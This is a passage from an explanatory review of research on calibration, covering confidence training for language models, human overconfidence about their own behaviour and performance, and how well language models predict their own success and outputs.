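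The final test used 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. The trained model got 33% of them right. It scored higher on the reward formula than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size.

Chandak and colleagues then tested the model, without news excerpts, on three sets of questions with settled answers: GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). The model's calibration improved on all three, so the benefits of training on forecasts carried over to factual questions. Improving forecasts by training on trivia would require transfer in the opposite direction.

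The experiment doesn't show how much the model learned about its own knowledge. The model could have improved just by becoming less confident overall, and the three tests can't rule this out because none of them is easy enough for a model of this size.

Some of the training questions may also have tested recall rather than forecasting. Alibaba has not published a knowledge cutoff for Qwen3, and the model's own answers about its cutoff are most often October 2023 or June 2024. The questions covered events from January 2024 onwards, so its pretraining data may have included some of the outcomes. Most of the questions probably still required forecasting.

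In a smaller experiment, the format of the forecasts mattered a great deal. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold and another on 20,000 open-ended questions. On new open-ended forecasts, the yes-or-no training raised the average score on the formula only from −0.009 to 0.004, while the open-ended training raised it to 0.086. The open-ended training didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. These scores combine accuracy with calibration, so we can't tell from them whether calibration carried over. But if training on one format of forecast helps so little with another, training on multiple-choice trivia may not help much with yes-or-no forecasts, even if it makes no difference that trivia is about the past and forecasts are about the future.

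### Trained on mathematics, tested on facts

Mathematics is popular for this kind of training because a computer can check the answers. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on it, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Both groups used a reward equivalent to the one above. Finlay and colleagues tried several rewards. In the version they recommend, the model states its confidence twice. It estimates how often it would solve a problem before working on it, and afterwards it estimates how likely its answer is to be right.

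The table shows how the three groups' models performed on factual questions. Discrimination is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative.

| Test | Model | ECE before | ECE after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Wu and colleagues, 4B | 0.821 | 0.459 | 0.561 | 0.704 |
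| SimpleQA | Zhang and colleagues, 8B | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.564 | 0.591 |
| SimpleQA | Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| SimpleQA | Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | Zhang and colleagues, 8B | 0.735 | 0.599 | 0.563 | 0.691 |
| TriviaQA | Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
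| GPQA-Diamond | Finlay and colleagues, 7B | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Finlay and colleagues, 30B | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |

Calibration error fell in every row. In most rows discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also rose. A general cut in confidence can't explain that rise, because subtracting the same amount from the confidence in every answer leaves their order unchanged. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, where calibration error fell by more than three quarters but discrimination did not improve.

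After training, the model was still very overconfident on SimpleQA. It got only 6% of the questions right, and its calibration error of 0.459 implies that it was about 52% confident on average, down from 88%. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration there as comparable to that of much larger models, and conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was almost the same (0.451), but GPT-5's was only 0.098. The model's discrimination of 0.704 is stronger evidence for a general skill. It was better than Gemini's 0.556, though well below GPT-5's 0.838.

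Wu and colleagues also tested a second source of confidence, a separate network called a critic. Their training method uses the critic to predict how much reward a response will get, and this prediction can serve as a probability that the answer is right. On hard mathematics problems, the critic was better calibrated than the model's written confidence, with an error of 0.061 against 0.177. On SimpleQA it was much worse calibrated (0.665 against 0.459), although it was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the method that is best calibrated on the training subject may be a bad choice for other subjects.

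Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction, by training a copy of their 4-billion-parameter model on factual questions and testing it on mathematics. On problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.103, compared with 0.131 for a copy trained on mathematics. The copy trained on facts was better calibrated on four of the five mathematics tests, but its discrimination improved only about half to three quarters as much as that of the other copy.

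Training on facts thus helped a great deal with mathematics, but training on mathematics left this model badly overconfident about facts. A plausible reason is that the factual questions were harder. Before training, the model got between 1% and 16% of the questions right on the factual tests but 59% on the AMC. Training on questions that a model mostly gets wrong teaches it to state low probabilities, which helps on any test where it used to be overconfident. Training on problems it mostly gets right does less to lower its stated probabilities.

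The copy trained on facts was less confident on a harder test, though, so it hadn't simply learned one low number. Its accuracy and calibration error imply an average confidence of at least 68% on MATH500, a fairly easy test, and at most 52% on the much harder AIME 2024. Its accuracy fell far more, from 80% to 24%, so it adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty, as people and untrained models do.

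### Eighty per cent for everything

One of Finlay and colleagues' comparison models did learn to give about the same confidence for every problem. They trained it to state its confidence only before working on a problem, and on mathematics it had an excellent ECE of 0.023. But its discrimination was 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished the problems it got right from those it got wrong. The last column of the table below shows the average confidence implied by the model's accuracy and calibration error.

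| Test | Right | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 80.5% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 80.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 0.190 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 80.5% |

The model apparently gave its confidence as about 80% whatever the question. This made it well calibrated on mathematics, where it got 83% right, and very poorly calibrated on SimpleQA. If the only other test had been on a subject where it got 80% right, its calibration would have seemed to carry over perfectly.

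Something similar may have happened in a study of scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 published experimental results and asked for the probability that another experiment, whose result the models couldn't see, supported a hypothesis. The hypothesis might be that a drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. These questions resemble forecasts, except that the experiment has already taken place.

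Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking hypotheses but underestimated the probability that they were true. Their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward based on the Brier score improved its calibration and discrimination.

To see whether this carried over, Igoe and colleagues trained a version of the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance, measured by Brier score, when the third area was drug effects, but only 26% when it was links between genes and human traits. The researchers split the score using Murphy's formula and found that calibration, but not discrimination, had carried over to the new areas.

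But Igoe and colleagues had chosen the hypotheses so that half were true in every area. A model that had learned only to centre its probabilities on 50% would have given the right average probability in the third area, even if it had learned nothing about that area. They acknowledge that this may account for the transfer. In a set of real forecasts, the proportion that come true could be 10% or 70%, and the forecaster doesn't find out which until later.

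### What the training teaches

The results make more sense if one treats a stated probability as a signal inside the model that the model converts into a number. The signal is stronger for answers that are more likely to be right. Discrimination depends mainly on the signal, while calibration also depends on the conversion.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, come close to separating the two. They had a model answer each question ten times and recorded how often its most common answer came up. They then measured how accurate answers with that level of agreement were, and trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. For example, if eight of the ten answers agreed, and answers with that much agreement were right 60% of the time, the model was trained to state a confidence of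 about 60%.

When the researchers skipped the conversion and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement, its discrimination was about the same, but its ECE on new academic questions was 0.31 rather than 0.05. Agreement was a good signal of which answers were right, but it overstated how often they were right.

After training on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia together, GPT-4.1-mini was much better calibrated on new questions of the same kinds. On school mathematics, for example, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.06. The effects on other subjects were smaller. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Discrimination improved modestly on all three, but the conversion from signal to confidence that the model learned on other questions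 didn't suit TruthfulQA, where it had already been fairly well calibrated.

Training also failed to carry over between two ways of asking about confidence. Steyvers and colleagues trained some copies of the model to state a probability and others to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Neither kind of training reliably improved performance on the other task, although the skills seem closely related, since a model that can put a probability on each question could compare the two. A copy trained on both tasks did better than one trained only to state probabilities, with an ECE of 0.15 on both the medical and the legal questions. Training on a variety of confidence tasks may therefore help more than extra training on one, although in a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, the combined training made the comparisons worse.

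In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) study what the signal consists of. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that they would choose the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' written confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, a probability read from the models' internal activations had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

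The researchers compared this trained confidence with the models' true accuracy on each question and with what they call output consistency. Consistency measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. With $M$ options and a probability $p_k$ on option $k$, it is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Consistency and accuracy usually go together, because when a competent model puts most of its probability on one answer, that answer is usually right. But a model that puts most of its probability on a wrong answer is consistent and inaccurate. For example, if it puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of three others, its consistency is 0.88, but its chance of choosing the right answer is 1%.

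The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, it tracked how consistently they chose the same answer, so they were far too confident when they reliably chose the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on new kinds of arithmetic, but their confidence tracked consistency on science and medicine.

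Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. First-person knowledge is about how settled the model is on an answer, which it reads from its own state. Third-person knowledge is about how well the model does on a topic, which an observer could also learn from its past results. The models gained first-person knowledge early in training and could use it on any subject. They gained third-person knowledge later, and it helped only on questions similar to those they had trained on. The training therefore doesn't seem to have taught a general sense of which questions are difficult.

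This fits the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that a model trained on trivia could distinguish the sums it was likely to get right but gave poorly calibrated probabilities for them. It also suggests that calibration training has a limit, because a model can't detect a firmly held false belief by checking its own confidence. But Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered immediately. A model that reasons first might find a contradiction and lower its confidence.

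### From facts to forecasts

None of these studies trained a model on factual questions and then tested it on events that hadn't happened yet. Chandak and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it went from forecasts to facts, and its success doesn't guarantee that calibration transfers the other way. A model that bases its confidence on how consistent its answers are could be well calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on elections.

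Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it gives the same answer to a trivia question in ten out of ten tries. Calibration training on trivia will teach it to state 90% confidence in such cases. If it is then asked who will win an election in which the favourite has a 60% chance, it may well name the favourite all ten times, since that is the best guess, and again state 90% confidence. It would be 30 points overconfident, even though the training worked as intended. Training on forecasts would correct this, because the model would learn how often favourites lose.

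The same problem would affect a method that Zhang and colleagues propose for adapting a model to a new subject without knowing the right answers. The method trains the model's confidence to match the agreement among 32 answers to the same question. On a set of factual questions from web searches, this reduced the calibration error of a model already trained on mathematics from 0.730 to 0.290. The method could be applied to forecasts without waiting for the results, but if all 32 answers named the favourite, it would train the model to be certain that the favourite will win.

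Chandak and colleagues have released their questions, code and models, so another group could fairly easily run the missing experiment by training the same Qwen3 model on factual questions of similar difficulty, with the same reward and answer format, and scoring its forecasts of later events. If the model mostly learned to base its confidence on how often its own answers agree, it should be most overconfident on forecasts with a clear favourite, where all its answers are the same.

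## How well do people predict their own behaviour?

In most studies, people are overconfident about their own behaviour too, though by how much depends on what they are predicting. We might expect better calibration here than in election forecasts, because people have some control over what they do and know their own plans, whereas someone forecasting an election has almost no influence over the result and knows little about it that others don't.

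People may predict what they will choose to do, such as whether they will vote, or how well they will perform, such as their mark in an exam. They may also predict what will happen to them, such as whether a relationship will last, which is partly up to someone else.

### The coming months at university

In 1990, Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross asked students to predict their own actions and experiences over the coming months and rate their confidence in each prediction. In a companion paper, *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990) had students predict which of two responses a particular peer would give in various situations. The two papers covered more than 10,000 predictions, and Plous, in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 points. Overconfidence on trivia was similar,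 at 8.6 points in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 study and 15 in Egan's survey. But Plous's figure pools predictions about oneself with predictions about others, so it doesn't show which kind is better calibrated.

Students were most overconfident when their prediction went against the base rate, meaning that they expected something that happens to few students. An invented example shows how this can happen even when people have insight into themselves. Suppose 20% of students drop a course during the year. Half of those who will drop one predict it, and so do 10% of those who won't. Of every 100 students, 18 predict that they will drop a course, and 10 of them (56%) are right. The other 82 predict that they won't, and 72 of them (88%) are right. If everyone is 85% confident, the group is only 3 points overconfident overall, but those who expect to drop a course are overconfident by 29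 points. Their prediction is still informative, since 56% is far above the base rate of 20%, but their confidence doesn't allow for how few students drop a course.

### Flowers, votes and blood

People typically believe they are more generous than their peers. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether this is because people misjudge themselves or misjudge others. In one large class at Cornell University, 83% of students predicted that they would buy flowers in a charity drive, and they expected 55% of their classmates to do so. Four weeks later, 43% had bought flowers. The students' predictions were 40 percentage points too high for themselves and 12 points too high for their classmates.

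These were yes-or-no predictions, so they don't measure calibration directly, but we can work out the highest accuracy the students could have had. Even if everyone who bought flowers had predicted it, another 40% of the class said they would buy some and didn't. At most 60% of the predictions were right, so the students were overconfident if their average confidence was above 60%. In a later study by Epley and Dunning, 90% of another class said they would vote in a presidential election and 69% did. As many as 79% of those predictions may have been right, so this class may have been no more overconfident than people are about trivia.

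Koehler and Poon proposed in 2006 that people predict their own actions mainly from how strongly they intend to do them, and give too little weight to what might stop them. They asked university students how likely they were to give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. The students' predictions closely followed the strength of their intentions, but actual donations rose much less with intention, and only 20% of the students gave blood.

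In another experiment, Koehler and Poon asked people to estimate the chance that they would take part in an online survey for a student's project. Some learned that their help was crucial to the project rather than merely useful. This strengthened their intentions and raised their predictions but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey had little effect on predictions but a substantial effect on participation.

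Strong intentions don't always lead to poor predictions. Researchers interviewed shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project, and later reached 130 of them. The shoppers had given themselves a 92% chance, on average, of finishing within 30 days, and 75% had finished. Of the 87 who had said 100%, 85% had finished, slightly better than the 80% accuracy typical of trivia answers that people call certain. In a telephone survey, 266 people picked a household project or leisure activity they hadn't yet started. They gave themselves a 67% chance of completing it within three months, but 31% did.

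Overconfidence was 17 points among the shoppers and 36 in the telephone survey, broadly consistent with the hard-easy effect. Between the two groups, confidence fell by 0.57 points for every point that the completion rate fell, a larger adjustment than the 0.37 for untrained people on trivia. But the two groups were different people with different projects, and they could state any probability from 0 to 100%, which allows lower answers than a two-answer trivia test does. Asking people to think about obstacles before predicting didn't lower their predictions in either study.

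### Finishing on time

Completion times depend on both choice and performance, because a student has to sit down to write an essay and then write it at the expected speed. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students who eventually finished had predicted 34 days and took 55. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had given for if everything went as badly as it could. Yet predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so the predictions were a good guide to who would finish sooner.

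Two further studies by Buehler and colleagues also asked for the probability of finishing by the predicted time, which allows a comparison with trivia.

| | Mean confidence | Finished by then | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic projects due to be done within a week | 74.1% | 37.1% | 37 |
| Other projects due to be done within a week | 69.9% | 42.5% | 27 |
| Academic projects due to be done within two weeks | 83.5% | 43.6% | 40 |

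Difficulty could explain a good part of this. In the 1977 trivia study, people were right 64% of the time and overconfident by 8.6 points. If overconfidence rises by 0.63 points for every point that accuracy falls, as it did for untrained people on the 500-question test, overconfidence would be 21 to 25 points at these completion rates. The students were overconfident by more than that in every row. The estimate is rough, though, because two-answer trivia tests don't normally produce accuracy this low.

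The students had also chosen the dates themselves, so a student who wanted to be 74% sure of finishing on time could name a later date, whereas someone taking a trivia test can't make the questions easier. Naming a later date didn't help much in another study, which Buehler and colleagues reported in 2002. Students gave one date by which they were 50% sure of finishing an assignment and another by which they were 99% sure. Only 13% finished by the 50% date, and only 45% by the 99% date.

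How overconfident people look can depend on which date the researcher asks about. In the first of the two studies in the table, 62 students had an external deadline for their academic project. Only 39% finished by the time they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline. If the researchers had instead asked for the chance of meeting the deadline, students who answered 80% would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

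Buehler and colleagues had some students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, and only 1% were about problems with earlier projects. In another experiment, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment that took about an hour. Recalling when they usually finished such work made no significant difference to their optimism. But the optimism disappeared among students who also had to work out what date their past record implied and describe how they might come to finish then. Of these students, 60% finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of those who got no prompting.

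The predictions were no more accurate, however. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days without prompting, because some students now predicted dates that were too late. The trivia course for Canadian intelligence analysts similarly lowered confidence without improving judgment.

### Predicting a grade

Students who do badly in exams tend to expect much better grades than they get. In *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023) asked 176 psychology students to predict their grade before each of four exams and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The quarter of students with the lowest marks overpredicted the most. Their confidence in these predictions didn't fall during the semester, even though they had seen their earlier results.

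Predictions got somewhat closer to results over the semester, but in one of the two groups this was because marks rose rather than because students lowered their predictions. Rewarding accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. *Unrealistic Optimism in the Pursuit of Academic Success* describes two semester-long classes in which students could earn extra credit for accurately predicting their marks on four exams. The accuracy of their predictions hardly changed. Four exams may provide too little feedback, whereas a single session of trivia training provides 200 results.

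It is tempting to conclude that weak students are especially bad at judging themselves. Meeran, Goodwin and Yalabik (2016), in *A parsimonious explanation of observed biases when forecasting one's own performance*, offer a simpler explanation. They suggest that a student starts from a typical mark $G$ and adjusts it towards their own ability, but not far enough. If the student's own assessment is otherwise unbiased, and we ignore noise, the forecast is

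$$F = (1-w)\,G + wA$$

where $A$ is the mark the student will get and $w$ is the weight they give to their own assessment. Suppose that $G$ is 72% and $w$ is 0.4. A student heading for 50% will forecast 63%, and one heading for 90% will forecast 79%. The weak student looks overconfident and the strong one underconfident, although both know their own ability perfectly well and make the same mistake in using it.

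Meeran and colleagues tested this on forecasts from six multiple-choice tests at the University of Bath. They used students' forecasts of their own marks to calculate the typical mark the students must have started from. In the five tests where students also forecast the class average, that forecast was very close to the calculated mark, and the average forecast was always between 70% and 75%. The weight $w$ works like the 0.37 ratio on trivia, since in both cases people's expectations change too little as their performance changes. This is some evidence that the two kinds of judgment share a flaw, but a forecast mark isn't a probability, so it doesn't show whether students were well calibrated about the chance of reaching it.

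Predictions of rank are harder to interpret because they also depend on what people believe about everyone else. The ABA Journal reports a survey of 629 incoming law students at the University of Illinois, nearly all of whom expected to finish in the top half of their class. They could have judged their own work correctly but underestimated their classmates. In a study of runners described by the business school IESE, those who wrongly expected to do worse than average predicted their own race times fairly accurately but overestimated the other runners.

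### Do other people know better?

People are often too optimistic about themselves, so their peers might predict their behaviour better. Helzer and Dunning, in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* (2012), found that peers' predictions were less biased because they were less overoptimistic, but showed no better discrimination, since they correlated with what happened only as well as people's predictions about themselves.

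Outsiders can also be too pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers information about students doing the computer assignment, including each student's own prediction. The students expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers expected 8.5. The observers thought much more than the students about the students' past record and about what could go wrong, but their predictions were off by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students, though the difference was not statistically significant. The students had finished this assignment earlier than they usually finished their work, so paying attention to the past made the observers too pessimistic.

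People do sometimes predict themselves better than others can. Shrauger and colleagues reported in 1996 that people predicted some of their own mundane behaviour more accurately than their peers did. Spain, Eaton and Funder found the same for emotional reactions in 2000. In the essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Simine Vazire argues that people are the best judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, while those who know them well are better judges of their visible behaviour, such as assertiveness.

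For behaviour that matters more, people often lose their advantage over others in predicting what they will do. Surgical trainees' views of their own skill didn't predict their results on a standardised exam, but their supervisors' and fellow trainees' views did. Epley and Dunning had students rate their romantic relationships on five scales and answer three quick questions about them. Strangers who read the answers were as good as the students at predicting whether the relationship would last another six months.

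People may not be calibrated about their own behaviour even where they know themselves better than others do. Suppose Hana makes 20 plans. She gives ten of them a 95% chance and carries out seven, and gives the other ten a 70% chance and carries out three. Her forecasts are higher for the plans she is more likely to carry out, but they are too high for both groups. Her roommate gives every plan a 50% chance, which doesn't distinguish between the groups but matches the 10 plans out of 20 that Hana carries out.

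| | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 32.5 | 0.10 | 0.321 |
| Her roommate | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Hana, after subtracting 32.5 points | 0 | 0.10 | 0.216 |

Discrimination here is the gap between the mean probabilities for plans that succeeded and plans that failed. Unlike her roommate, Hana can tell which of her plans are more likely to succeed. The roommate still has the better Brier score, because Hana is so overconfident that knowing she carries out half of her plans improves the score more than her insight does. Combining the two kinds of knowledge gives the best score. A study that reports only correlations would show that Hana predicts herself better than her roommate does, but not that her probabilities are far too high.

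### The same people on trivia and on themselves

Very few studies have measured the same people's calibration on both factual questions and predictions about themselves. Pitz came close with a group-level comparison of population statements and grade predictions, but the two tasks weren't equally difficult.

The best evidence on whether the same people are overconfident about both their knowledge and their own behaviour comes from predictions of performance. West and Stanovich (1997), in *The Domain Specificity and Generality of Overconfidence*, gave 123 students a general-knowledge test and a game in which they slid pennies towards a target, predicting their performance before each round. The correlations between overconfidence on the two tasks ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, overconfidence on general knowledge accounts for only about 6% of the variation in overconfidence about the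 game. Noise in both scores may have made the link look weaker than it is.

Evidence from forecasts is slightly more encouraging. In *Judgemental probability forecasts for personal and impersonal events*, Wright and Ayton (1989) had people estimate the probability of events in their own lives, their peers' lives and the wider world over the next four weeks. How desirable and controllable the events seemed affected the three kinds of forecast in different but predictable ways. Individuals were also somewhat consistent in how they forecast and how reliable their forecasts were. Someone's record on world events may therefore help to judge how far to trust their predictions about themselves. But the study tested only forecasts, so it doesn't show whether a trivia score would help.

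No one appears to have tested whether people who are better calibrated on trivia are also better calibrated about what they will choose to do. If Koehler and Poon are right, the link is probably weak, because a trivia test doesn't measure how strongly someone intends to do something. Two people with the same trivia score could both have a 20% chance of giving blood, but the one with the stronger intention would predict a much higher chance and so be much more overconfident.

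## How well do language models predict their own performance and behaviour?

A language model can predict whether it will succeed at a task, such as fixing a bug, or what it will say or choose, such as whether it will refuse a request. Predicting success requires estimating whether its work will be good enough, while predicting a choice only requires information about how it usually behaves. Both kinds of prediction are easier to test on models than on people, because making a prediction can change what a person does. Someone who tells a researcher that they will vote, for example, may then feel they ought to. With a model, a researcher can avoid this problem by giving it the task in a new conversation that doesn't include the prediction.

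### Will the code work?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result. Every model was overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

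Overconfidence can be much greater on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from real software projects, typically requiring changes to several files. After a model wrote a solution, a fresh copy of the same model read it without being able to run it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

The table's last column is a rough estimate of how overconfident models would be on equally hard factual questions. It extends Michael and colleagues' factual results to lower accuracy, again assuming that confidence falls by 0.56 points for every point accuracy falls.

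| | Mean confidence | Succeeded | Overconfidence (points) | Expected on equally hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 | 32 |

Difficulty could therefore explain nearly all of Claude's overconfidence and most of GPT's, but leaves a large part of Gemini's unexplained. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for predictions before any code existed, Gemini's averaged 99%.

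Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help the models judge it. Discrimination, the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a success than to a failure, was 0.64 for Claude before the work and 0.55 after it. For GPT, it was 0.62 before and 0.58 after. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but one case shows how a finished solution might mislead. Before adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, a model gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a plausible solution that in fact failed, it raised its estimate to 82%.

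Kaddour and colleagues also asked Claude for its probability of success during each attempt. Its average answer was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Since 27% of the attempts succeeded, Claude went from 31 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident, and its average confidence must have matched the success rate at some point in between. But its confidence fell by 46 points on the attempts that succeeded and 38 points on those that failed, so the drop didn't track which attempts were going wrong.

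Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on correct solutions (11 points) as on incorrect ones (12 points), similar to the general drop in confidence that trivia training produces in people. Claude's fell by 8 points on correct solutions and 16 on incorrect ones, which suggests that looking for bugs helped it find some, although this difference too could be due to chance.

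### What models learn from failing

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract it accepted, the model earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them.

If the chance of success is $p$, accepting a contract earns $2p-1$ dollars on average. A model that estimates its chance at 70% when it is 50% would predict average earnings of 40 cents per contract, but it averages zero. If it correctly predicted which half of the tasks it could do, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

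All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time on average even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and it earned about nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 lowered their predictions somewhat, declined many more contracts and earned much more. They became only slightly better at recognising which tasks they could do, but they already had some ability to do this, so turning down the contracts that looked worst raised their earnings. A model without this ability would have earned nothing on average, however many contracts it declined.

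The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, though somewhat risk-averse. This is some evidence that these probabilities reflect whatever guides the models' choices, and that the bad decisions came from overconfidence.

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new probability after every step of a long programming task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Opus 4.5. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy reading about it.

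### Newer models, and a model trained to predict failure

More recent studies also find overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of completing each one. On the easier of two sets of tasks, overconfidence ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, these figures rose to 15 and 41 points, because the models' predictions fell less than their success rates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its sets of agent tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

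Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, how long a task would take them (*AgentTime*). The models mostly overestimated the time, whereas Buehler and colleagues' students finished their theses three weeks later than they had predicted. So models can overestimate both their chance of success and the time they need. But these forecasts don't measure calibration, because a predicted time isn't a probability.

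Training can improve a model's predictions of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step the model output a probability that it would finish the task, and training rewarded it according to the Brier score of these predictions. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

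Most of the improvement came from recognising hard tasks. From its first step, the trained model could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task. Hathidara measures these abilities separately because one overall score can hide the difference. If a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts at one task and one of ten at another, it can be perfectly calibrated by always giving 90% confidence for the first and 10% for the second, but its confidence won't show which attempts are going wrong.

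A model can appear to know how well it is doing when its confidence only tracks the number of steps it has taken. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara found that a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success better than the trained model's confidence did in two of three environments. The trained model's confidence still contained some information beyond step number and output length, which it hadn't before training.

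### Predicting one's own next word

A model's prediction that its code will work can be checked by running the code. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether models could predict what they would say, regardless of whether it was correct. For example, models were asked for the second character of the answer they would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to reply immediately, without writing out the answer first.

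Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always given the most common answer for each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If both models had only learned patterns from the examples, neither should have been consistently better at predicting the first model's behaviour.

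Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama was right about itself 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Because both models had this advantage, it can't be explained by one of them being easier to predict or better at predicting.

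Binder and colleagues also measured a kind of calibration. Suppose that, when asked to name an animal, a model says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated model asked to predict that character should answer "a" about 70% of the time. On one such task, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its behaviour was 23.0 before training and 8.7 afterwards. For the other model trained on Llama's behaviour, the gap was 21.3. Llama had learned something about how likely its other answers were, even though the training used only its most common answer to each prompt.

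The probabilities in this test come from counting the model's answers over 20 tries, not from probabilities the model states. A model could therefore do well on the test and still state 95% confidence in every answer.

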